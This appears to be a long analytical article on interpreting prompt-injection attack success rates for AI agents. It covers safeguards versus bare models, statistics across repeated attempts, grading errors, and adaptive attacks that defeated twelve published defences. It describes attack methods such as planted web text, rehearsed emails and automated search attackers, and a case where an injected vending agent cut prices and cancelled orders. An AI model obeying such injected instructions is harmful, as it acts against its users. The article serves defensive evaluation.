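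The "without safeguards" column shows results for the model running inside the software of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, with the probes switched off. A company that writes its own browser agent won't have Cowork's software, so its rate could be higher or lower than 3.70%. Cowork's customers don't get the 3.70% configuration either, because Cowork always runs probes, even when auto mode is off. Anthropic gives no browser rate for Cowork with probes alone, so customers who turn auto mode off have no figure for their setup.

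### How the ranking of models can change

In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5, the larger and more expensive model. With auto mode, both rates were zero. Readers need both the model and product figures to see that Sonnet 5 was more resistant without safeguards and that the difference disappeared with auto mode.

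Sonnet 5's advantage is less clear in the per-scenario results. With 1,290 attempts per model, the two rates imply about 12 successful attacks on Sonnet 5 and 48 on Opus 5. But attackers broke Sonnet 5 in nearly as many scenarios as Opus 5, 9 compared with 11. Most of the gap in successful attempts arose because an attack that worked on Opus 5 tended to work again in the same scenario. With reasoning off, the difference was larger, and attackers broke Sonnet 5 in 7 scenarios and Opus 5 in 15. In computer use, Opus 5 did better, with attacks succeeding in 0.54% of attempts compared with 2.25% for Sonnet 5.

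In the card for Opus 4.8, adding safeguards reverses which of two models is more vulnerable to attacks in the browser. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not yet on sale, and 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rates were 2.4% and 0.5%. The number of broken scenarios also reversed, from 18 for Mythos Preview and 81 for Opus 4.8 without safeguards to 8 and 5 with them, although a difference of three scenarios could be chance.

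Products can also have the same attack success rate when their underlying models differ greatly in resistance. With auto mode, Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had a browser attack success rate of zero, as did Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Without safeguards, its rate was 29.7%, about eight times that of Opus 5. If the safeguards failed or were unavailable, a customer relying on Mythos 5 would therefore be much more vulnerable than one relying on Opus 5.

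### Why the layers' miss rates can't be multiplied

If a scanner misses 10% of attacks and a check on actions misses 10%, it seems natural to conclude that 1% will get past both. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 encourages this way of thinking. It describes the probes and the classifier as layers that "fail independently", because probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions. Working at different points does mean that an attack has to get past both. But it doesn't make their failures independent in the statistical sense, which is what multiplication requires. The chance that both layers miss an attack is

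P(scanner misses) × P(check misses, given that the scanner missed).

The second term equals the check's ordinary miss rate only if the attacks that get past the scanner are no harder for the check to catch than other attacks.

Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks, 90 crude and 10 subtle. When each layer is tested alone, the scanner misses all 10 subtle attacks, and the check misses 8 of them plus 2 crude ones. Multiplying the two 10% miss rates gives a predicted success rate of 1%, but the 8 subtle attacks that both layers miss will all succeed, so the true rate is 8%. An attacker who knows how both layers work will send only subtle attacks, and 80% of those will succeed.

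The combined rate could also be lower than multiplication suggests. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they could miss anywhere from 0% to 10%, with 0% meaning that the check caught everything the scanner missed. This is a good reason to combine layers that work in different ways. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the injected text, so wording that gets past the probes won't necessarily get an action past the classifier. However, both may miss an injection that asks for something close to the user's own request, because it looks ordinary. Anthropic is more cautious in its account of how auto mode works than in the card. It acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent might also get past the classifier, and claims only that beating both layers is much harder than beating one.

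Anthropic's results show that multiplying success rates across layers can give very wrong estimates when the model itself is counted as a layer. In the browser test from May, safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, about 1.6% of the original rate. If safeguards had the same effect on every model, they would have cut Mythos Preview's rate from 5.9% to about 0.09%. The measured rate was 2.4%, more than 25 times as high. Similarly, in coding, probes removed about 70% of the successful attacks against Opus 4.8 but lowered the rate for Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

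One explanation is that the attacks that fool a resistant model are unusually well disguised, and so also hard for safeguards to detect. Another is that the probes worked less well on the Mythos models, since Anthropic trains probes on models' internal representations and may need different ones for different models. The published rates aren't enough to tell which is right. Either way, the only reliable way to learn how well a model and its safeguards work together is to test them together, preferably with attacks developed against the whole combination.

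### Reading one kind of figure as the other

Anyone who mistakes a product's attack success rate for the model's will expect protection they may not have. The headline of The Decoder's article on Opus 5 suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in the browser. The article explained that the zero success rate depends on auto mode, and that Sonnet 5 does better without it, but a company that read only the headline and built a browser agent on the API would be relying on software it didn't have. The same caution applies to the later outside test that Willison discusses. None of the 720 attacks on three Claude models in Claude Code succeeded, but those models were also running in auto mode.

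A buyer can also make the opposite mistake and give up a better product for no gain in security. Suppose a company wants an agent for Cowork and picks Sonnet 5 over Opus 5 because its attack success rate is 0.93% rather than 3.70%. The company has chosen the less capable model because of a difference that auto mode removed in Anthropic's test. If it can keep auto mode on, it should give more weight to how well each model does the work.

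Sometimes only the developer knows whether a rate measures the model alone or the model with safeguards. When Anthropic compared its models with competitors' on a benchmark from Gray Swan, it tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, the addresses customers' software uses to reach a model. Anthropic notes that these endpoints may or may not include safeguards. If OpenAI runs a hidden scanner on its endpoint, the 20.0% that Anthropic reports for GPT-5.6 Sol after 15 attempts makes the model itself look more resistant than it is. If there is no scanner, a product that adds safeguards to the same model could have a lower rate. Either way, the rate describes the protection a customer of that endpoint would have had on the day of the test, but the customer can't tell what provided it or whether it will still be there next month.

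Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same, as they did in Claude for Chrome in 2025. More recently, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser fell from 0.5% in May to 0.08% in July, while the model-only rate was 31.5% both times. That drop may be partly luck, since attacks succeeded in five scenarios in May and one in July.

Changes can also weaken or remove protection. Anthropic can temporarily turn off auto mode from its servers, and new Claude Code sessions then start in manual mode. The model behind the classifier can also change. It was Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described auto mode's design, but the current guide lists Sonnet 5 as the default, and customers can choose another model. Anthropic documents these changes, but a customer who installs updates without reading the notes could easily miss them. A company that relies on a product figure should therefore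 rerun its own tests after a major update.

### What the safeguards cost

An agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate is incomplete without the share of user tasks the agent finishes.

The experiment in Help Net Security's article compared PromptGuard, a scanner, with PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, which trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Under one attack on the same small model, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections, so someone who compared only attack success rates would choose it. But the agent behind PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE. PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including the parts the agent needs for its work.

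Training can have the same drawback. Agents may learn to give up whenever they meet something suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. To detect this, a tester also needs the completion rate when there is no attack. The model trained with PIPETTE finished 64.95% of tasks without an attack, compared with 61.86% before training. If the benchmark had 97 tasks, as VentureBeat reports, the difference is three tasks. That is too small to show an improvement, but it is fair evidence that the training did not greatly reduce the model's ability to finish tasks.

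Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, a quick one that errs on the side of blocking and a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flagged. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% in a test with 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. No attacker was involved, so the 17% isn't an injection rate, but it suggests that the classifier has trouble judging what a user has authorised.

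A false alarm rate of 0.4% per action can still affect many tasks. If a long task needs 100 checked actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Claude Code limits the disruption by telling the agent to look for a safer way to do the job when it blocks an action. It stops and asks the user only after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and if the run is unattended, it ends the run instead. Some tasks will take longer and a few will fail, but a rate per action doesn't show how many.

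Developers have to choose between stopping more attacks and blocking less legitimate work, but they usually report only how many attacks succeed. In coding with safeguards on, the per-attempt attack success rate rose from 0.43% for Opus 4.7 to 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a slight regression, which understates a nearly fivefold increase, and argues that Opus 4.8 better balances resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms. That may well be true, but Anthropic's prompt injection results include no false alarm rate for either model, so customers can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Anthropic also reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 in the browser without giving a task completion rate.

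### Which figure to ask for

A company that builds its own agent on an API should ask the developer for the model-only rate and a description of the software the model ran in during testing. The company will also have to test the finished agent with its own safeguards in place.

A team that runs a product such as Claude Code through a cloud platform should ask for an attack success rate measured on that platform, with the same model and in the mode its agents will use. If the developer has tested only the version it sells directly, the team should find out which safeguards the cloud version lacks before relying on the result. It should also ask whether the agent stops when a safeguard is unavailable, because a delay is less serious than an unprotected agent being hijacked without anyone noticing.

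A buyer of a finished product should ask for the attack success rate with the default settings, and for the share of tasks the agent completes under attack and in normal use. The model-only rate is also useful as a second figure. If two products have equally low attack success rates and complete tasks equally well, the one with the more resistant model is the better choice, because it will lose less protection if a safeguard breaks or an employee switches it off.

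An auditor needs the most detail: results with each layer switched off in turn and with all of them on, and whether the attackers knew about the safeguards and could practise against them. A researcher who wants to know whether models are becoming more resistant should use model-only rates, since a product's rate may fall only because its scanner improved.

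## Putting figures on the same number of attempts

Developers often report attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, even when the rates describe the bare model on the same surface. One developer may report the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and another the chance that at least one of 15 does. A simple formula for converting the first figure into the second gives far too high an answer for many published results.

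### The formula and how it fails

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Claude Opus 4.5 is an old model, but it makes a good test of the formula because attack success rates against it are available for three values of k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for 10 attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100 attempts, which is 36 percentage points too high.

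It is unclear which attacks these three rates cover. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has two charts of results from this benchmark, one for indirect attacks and one that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't identify the chart it used, and the card's text doesn't state the numbers. The combined chart is the likelier source, because Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives Opus 4.5 a rate of only 16.5% after 100 indirect attempts. However, Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors between the two cards, which may explain some of the difference. The three rates are still a fair test of the formula, which should work for any kind of attack if its assumptions hold, but 63% is not a reliable figure for indirect injection alone.

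The table applies the formula to these rates and to others in the Opus 4.6 card. All were measured without safeguards and with reasoning on, except possibly those for the Gray Swan benchmark, for which The Decoder doesn't report these settings.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
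| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 6.40% | 10 | 48% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% | 10 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimates are too high in all six rows, but by such different amounts that no single factor would correct them all. For Opus 4.5 in coding, the estimate is more than four times the reported rate.

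### Why the average misleads

The formula fails mainly because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. In a hypothetical test with 100 scenarios, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63 of them and no chance in the other 37. The average chance for a single attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or about 4.7%.

After 10 attempts per scenario, the attacker has broken about 54% of the 63 vulnerable scenarios, or about 34 of all 100. After 100 attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all 63, and further attempts add almost nothing. The resulting success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100 are very close to those reported for Opus 4.5. The formula gives 99% after 100 attempts because it assumes that each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, including the 37 in which the attacks never work.

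The close match doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 was immune in 37% of the benchmark's scenarios. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would produce similar curves, and different attacks might have succeeded in the hard ones.

In the most extreme mixture with the same average, attacks would always succeed in 4.7% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The rate after 100 attempts would then still be 4.7%. So a rate of 4.7% for one attempt is compatible with any rate from 4.7% to 99% for 100 attempts, even if attempts within each scenario are independent. A reader can't narrow this range without knowing how the successes were distributed across scenarios.

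The browser test in the Opus 4.6 card shows that successes can cluster in certain scenarios. Attackers made 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios and broke Opus 4.5 in 73 of them. Anthropic counts only injections that the model viewed. If Opus 4.5 viewed all 3,890, the per-attempt rate of 6.40% means about 249 successes, or an average of more than three per broken scenario. Once one injection had worked in a scenario, others were more likely to work there.

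An attacker who learns from failures could exceed even the upper end of the range, because the attempts are then not independent. In the system that Kurakin and colleagues built, teams of AI agents share notes and can look at the best attacks other agents have found, so their later attempts may be much better than their first ones. If a developer reports only the success rate of first attempts, the formula could underestimate such an attacker's chance of success.

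Figures for different numbers of attempts can sometimes show which system did better, because the attack success rate can't fall as attempts are added. Suppose that, on the same attacks and scenarios, System A has a rate of 2% after 15 attempts and System B has a rate of 5% after one. A's rate after one attempt must be 2% or less, and B's rate after 15 must be 5% or more, so A did better at both. If A's rate after 15 attempts were 8%, the reader would need A's rate after one attempt or B's rate after 15 to tell which system did better.

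### Fitting a curve instead

The usual repair for the formula is the beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own chance of breaking. It assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The rate is then

ASR at k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. When k is large, the share of unbroken scenarios shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α). A small α means that many scenarios have chances close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly.

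In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the model on jailbreaks, using 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. From 100 attempts at each request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also write that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

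A simpler method estimated a separate success rate for each request and applied the ordinary formula to each one. Its average error was 12.04 points. It accounts for some requests being harder to attack than others, but if all 100 attempts on a request failed, it predicts that every further attempt will fail too. One attack, which randomly altered letters, succeeded on 92.6% of requests after 1,000 attempts. The beta-binomial model predicted 89.4%, and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

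Feng and colleagues also show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random letter changes did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained attacker on 75.2%. A tester who tried each attack only once would have picked the weaker one to represent a persistent attacker.

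The beta-binomial model needs results for each scenario, which developers seldom publish. With only a few averages, its estimates can be far off. Choosing α and β to match the rates for Opus 4.5 at 1 and 10 attempts gives about 85% at 100 attempts. That is closer to the reported rate than 99%, but still 22 points too high. The invented test with two groups comes much closer because it includes scenarios where attacks never succeed, which a beta distribution can't represent.

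*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), another study of jailbreaks, ran into this problem. Some requests worked on nearly every attempt, others rarely did, and a large share never worked in 100 attempts. The researchers added a separate group for requests with no chance of success, but found that the model's assumptions still did not hold. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the more general claim that success rates follow a clean power law, the pattern that the k^(−α) term describes.

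All three studies concern jailbreaks, and the model assumes that attempts don't improve with practice. The model could help a tester decide how many attempts to run, but it shouldn't be used to fill in a missing rate when comparing prompt injection results. A one-attempt rate can't be safely converted to a many-attempt one, so a comparison needs rates at the same number of attempts (k).

### How persistence changes the result

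For Claude Opus 4.6, the effect of repeated attempts depended heavily on the surface. As attempts increased from one to 200, the attack success rate stayed at 0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 78.6% in computer use, or from 9.7% to 57.1% with safeguards on. Anthropic's system card gives the same figures as the VentureBeat report cited earlier.

The 0% attack success rate in coding comes from more attempts than press coverage suggests. VentureBeat reports it as "across 200 attempts", but Anthropic gave the attacker 200 attempts for each goal. The card doesn't give the number of goals, but there were probably 40, which would make about 8,000 attempts. The other coding rates at 200 attempts per goal are all multiples of 1/40, and Anthropic's later coding test had 40 scenarios.

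The same reasoning suggests that there were 14 goals in computer use. If so, an attacker with 200 attempts reached 11 of them without safeguards and 8 with safeguards. The safeguards protected only three of those 11 goals, although they cut the success rate for a single attempt by nearly half.

The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 also depends on the number of attempts. In computer use without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 28.0% against Opus 4.5, but after 200 attempts the success rate was 78.6% for both. The test therefore shows no improvement against a persistent attacker.

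In the standard reasoning mode, single attempts succeeded 19.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 35.4% of the time against Opus 4.5. After 200 attempts, the rates were 92.9% and 85.7%. Sonnet 4.5's large advantage had disappeared, but the difference after 200 attempts is only one goal if there were 14, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was worse against a persistent attacker.

Anthropic expects rates in real use to be lower than these because the attacker was optimised against Claude, the scenarios were simplified, and the agent could always find the injected text. These are good reasons not to treat 78.6% as a forecast, but they don't affect the comparison between one attempt and 200, because the conditions were the same for both.

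A single rate does not show this growth, and the same problem arises with other kinds of attacker budget. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) varied how much text an attacker could add around the malicious instruction. They measured this text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, and assumed the attacker had full access to the model's weights. One of their targets was a Llama 3 model trained with SecAlign, a defence that teaches a model to ignore instructions in data.

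| Tokens available | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% |

A defence that looks fairly strong at 20 tokens looks weak at 35. At 20 tokens, however, all the added text came after the malicious instruction, while larger token budgets also put text before it. The sharp rise in attack success between 20 and 25 tokens could therefore be due as much to the new position as to the five extra tokens.

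Pandya and colleagues ask researchers to examine more thoroughly how much text an attacker should be allowed, pointing out that a web page or email imposes no natural limit of 20 tokens. They don't set out a formal rule for judging defences, but their results support judging a defence by how its failure rate grows with the attacker's budget rather than by its rate at a single budget.

For attempts, this means publishing the rate at several values of k. If the rate has levelled off, more attempts of the same kind would probably add little. If it is still climbing at the largest k, the test stopped too early to show what a persistent attacker could achieve. The rate was still climbing in the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, where it nearly doubled between 10 and 100 attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat found no rates for repeated attempts in the documents for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3, though OpenAI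 has since published some for GPT-6 Astra.

### Which number of attempts is realistic

The right number of attempts, k, depends on how the attacker reaches the agent and what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. An attacker who plants a malicious web page loses almost nothing if it fails. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both point out that one such page could compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

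Suppose 5,000 agents read a page whose hidden text works 0.2% of the time. On average, it will hijack 10 of them, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the chance that it hijacks at least one is almost 100%, but that figure doesn't show how many are hijacked, and an attack on 10 users is worse than an attack on one. For a planted page, the per-attempt rate multiplied by the number of readers is therefore more useful than the ASR at 5,000 attempts.

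This calculation requires the success rate for the specific text planted on the page. A published per-attempt rate usually averages over many texts, including poor ones that an attacker would discard. An attacker who tests several texts and plants the best one should have a higher success rate than that average.

A targeted email is different because the attacker wants to reach one particular person's agent. If the agent warns its user about the first message, the second may never get through. The attacker may have only one or a few attempts, so the one-attempt rate is the natural starting point.

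But that attacker can also pay for access to a public model, build a rough copy of the target's agent, and try hundreds of emails on it before sending one. The victim sees a single attempt and can't know about the earlier failures. A one-attempt rate averages over texts that weren't tested beforehand, so it could badly understate the danger from an email the attacker has already seen work on the copy.

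Rehearsing an attack doesn't guarantee that it will work either, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition on the models where they had originally worked, and many failed. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

By a rough calculation, rehearsing on a copy of the agent could triple an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the attacker finds a working text in 57.1% of cases, the rate for Opus 4.6 in computer use after 200 attempts with safeguards on. If that text then works half the time on the real target, the attack succeeds about 29% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a single attempt. This combines results from two different tests, so it is an illustration and not an estimate for any product. It also assumes that the copy closely resembles the victim's agent, but in practice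 the attacker may not know what the user will ask, which tools the agent has, or what else it will read.

Developers could make rehearsal harder by watching for accounts that send many injections, but they can't do this for a model that people run on their own computers. A company using an open-weight model should therefore assume that a serious attacker has had as many attempts as they wanted.

For most buyers, the best choice is to compare rates at the largest number of attempts (k) that both developers report, and also at one attempt if their agents read a lot of public material. If the one-attempt rate is the only one both developers report, buyers can compare those rates but should treat the ranking against persistent attackers as unknown.

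### How much a small sample can show

Two rates for the same number of attempts can still differ by chance. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 claims that the model with new browser safeguards outperforms Opus 4.5 with the previous ones. Attacks succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%) against Opus 4.6 and four (1.03%) against Opus 4.5. A difference of one scenario is no evidence that either combination is safer. With 14 goals, the uncertainty is much greater. If an attacker reaches 11, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 95%.

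A result of zero needs a different calculation, because some common methods give it no uncertainty. The bootstrap, for example, repeatedly draws new samples from the results. If the results contain no successes, neither will the samples, and the method gives a range from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* warns about this and gives an exact upper limit of 3.6% for one such result.

The 3/n rule used earlier for OpenAI's email agents, known as the "rule of three", gives a useful 95% upper limit. For 100 trials, that limit is 3%. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives 3.6% for the same number of trials because it uses a slightly stricter convention.

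The 2.3% limit given earlier for Opus 5 applies to the share of similar scenarios that the same attacker would break within 10 attempts. It is based on 129 browser scenarios, none of which the attacker broke. Anthropic built these scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of the pages customers' agents visit, and the calculation can't correct for any difference between the two.

The attacker made 10 attempts in each scenario, for a total of 1,290. But 10 failures in one scenario may all have the same cause, such as a task that gives the agent no reason to follow the hidden text. They are good evidence about that scenario and much weaker evidence about others. Treating each attempt as a separate trial would lower the limit to about 0.23%, which is probably too low.

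Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if attempts in the same scenario are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. For the purpose of estimating the average rate, N attempts in groups of m are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. The browser results for Opus 4.5 imply that ρ was about 0.45, if the beta-binomial model is a reasonable fit. The 3,890 attempts were then worth only about 760 independent ones, or roughly two per scenario. Even an unlimited number of attempts in the same 389 scenarios would be worth fewer than 900. A tester who wants to know how an agent will handle new situations should usually pay for more scenarios before paying for more attempts in each.

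The coding result for Opus 4.6 is a more extreme case. If there were 8,000 attempts, treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 0.04%. If there were 40 goals, the upper limit on the share of similar goals that the attacker could reach would be about 7%. The 0.04% figure would be appropriate only if attempts at the same goal were no more alike than attempts at different goals. The same caution applies to the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code mentioned earlier.

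Published confidence intervals can have this fault too. Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82% for tool use, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval is reasonable for the attempts made in the competition but far too narrow as a guide to new tasks, because the competition had at most 18 tool-use scenarios and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results.

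### What a zero leaves out

These limits don't cover kinds of attack that were absent from the test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker from Gray Swan had failed to break Opus 4.5 in computer use with reasoning on, even with 200 attempts per goal and no safeguards. If there were 14 goals, the 95% upper limit was about 19%. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker. Against the same model, again with reasoning on and no safeguards, it succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts and reached 78.6% of goals within 200.

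The calculation behind the 19% limit was correct, but it used the first attacker's results and so described only how often that attacker would succeed. More attempts by the first attacker would have lowered the limit per attempt, and more goals would have lowered the limit per goal, but neither would have shown what the second attacker could do. A reader who sees a zero should therefore find out what the attacker could do before working out the upper limit.

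Grading errors can account for much of a low reported rate even when each attempt counts separately, and they distort results more when the attacker has many attempts. Suppose a system is completely secure but the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attempts as successes. The reported per-attempt rate would be only 0.1%. But if each scenario has 200 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, so the test would report an ASR at 200 of about 18%. Because a persistent attacker and an unreliable judge can produce very similar curves, a tester should check by hand any scenario with only one or two recorded successes.

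The 1.4% browser figure for Opus 4.5 may include false successes of this kind. Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge and found that it rarely missed a real success but could wrongly count failures as successes, so the true rate was probably somewhat lower. For the next version of the browser test, Anthropic instead used a program that checks the outcome directly.

A measured zero can't contain false successes, but it may leave out real ones that the judge missed. If a judge catches only 80% of broken scenarios, the upper limit for 0 of 129 rises from 2.3% to about 2.9%. Programs that check outcomes can also miss successes. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent uses the right tool with inputs that almost exactly match the attacker's, so an agent that carried out the attacker's request in noticeably different words would count as having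 resisted.

Corrected grading can also make old figures unusable, as it did for Opus 4.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Under the corrected grading, Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning off had an attack success rate of 14.8% after 100 indirect attempts, close to Opus 4.5's 16.5%. A reader who compared the new model's rate in its own card with the old model's rate in the earlier card could mistake a change in grading for a change in security.

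## Checking whether the attacks were adapted to the system tested

A test can allow hundreds of attempts and still be easy to pass if every attempt uses text written for another system. A reader who has recorded where the attacks came from should also find out whether the attacker could change them in response to the system being tested.

### Four levels of attack

Static attacks, the fixed texts found in many public benchmarks, are the weakest. If they often succeed, the system is easy to attack, because any criminal can copy the texts. A low success rate shows only that the system resists those particular texts, which its developer may have used in training.

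Transferred attacks are usually stronger, because they have already worked on another system. If few of them succeed, the system would probably resist a criminal who plants the same text for every agent, but it may still have weaknesses of its own. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's automated attacker that practised on nine models. Attacks that had beaten one model did not always work on the other eight.

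A transferred attack can be very effective if the practice system closely resembles the target. The finished attacker, GPT-Red, practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. Its attacks made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

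Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the system being tested, are stronger still. A low success rate against them shows that one attacker with a certain budget looked for weaknesses in that system and rarely found any.

The strongest level is an informed adaptive attack, in which the attacker also knows how the system's defences work. A low success rate at this level is the best evidence of the four levels, because it doesn't depend on the attacker not knowing the defences. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know a system's design.

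Tests of a defence called MELON show how much the level of adaptation can matter. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same action both times. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested it with the model Llama 3.3 70B in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A static attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 76% for an adaptive attacker that knew nothing about MELON and 95% for one that knew about it.

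Some of the rise from 23% to 76% probably comes from the number of attempts, since the static attack was a single template and the adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries in each scenario. Wallace and colleagues separated the effect of more attempts from the effect of adaptation in an experiment with direct injections. They compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. With the same number of attempts, the second attacker broke more of the test cases, especially when that number was large.

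### How twelve defences failed

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, including MELON. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of the new attacks |
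|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds markers or reminders to the model's input | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign: 96%; StruQ and Circuit Breakers: 100% |
| Filtering | Scans text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that an injection should disturb | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

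RPO and Circuit Breakers are defenses against jailbreaks. The researchers attacked the other ten defenses with prompt injections. The rates for filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

The researchers chose the kind of attacker that seemed most likely to beat each defence. One was a search in which a language model wrote variations on earlier attempts, a second model scored the results, and the best attempts were varied again in the next round. Another used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model so that it produced more of whatever scored well. A third, which they used only on RPO, used the target model's internal workings to calculate changes to the text. The last kind was human attackers, more than 500 of whom competed for $20,000 in prizes.

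The human competitors did best. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Much of the human advantage came from having many people try, though. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The original tests missed these weaknesses mainly because some inventors tried only static attacks from earlier work, while others used general-purpose automated attackers with small computing budgets and didn't adapt them to the defence. AgentDojo, a public benchmark that several of them used, supplies only static attacks. Some inventors had also built their defences using known attacks, so testing with similar attacks showed little about how the defences would handle unfamiliar ones. Researchers had made the same mistake a decade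 earlier with defences for image classifiers.

The size of the failure also depends on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, which should worry anyone who relies on static tests. With Spotlighting it succeeded in 47%, so Spotlighting seems to have given some protection, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences offered none. They expect that a larger budget would produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

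These results are also a reason to give less weight to the 1.75% attack success rate that Meta reported for LlamaFirewall. PromptGuard is one of LlamaFirewall's components, and the search succeeded against it 94% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tested PromptGuard alone, so the full set of guardrails might do better. But the 1.75% comes from static attacks, so it is weak evidence of how LlamaFirewall would perform against an attacker who can adapt.

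### Newer defences and a possible exception

Static tests still overstated security in a more recent study. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the same defences, covering all four types, on two small open models. It compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

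They argue that these defences all judge whether a text resembles an injection, so an attacker can evade them by rewording the text without changing its goal. Their own defence, RETA, instead trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request.

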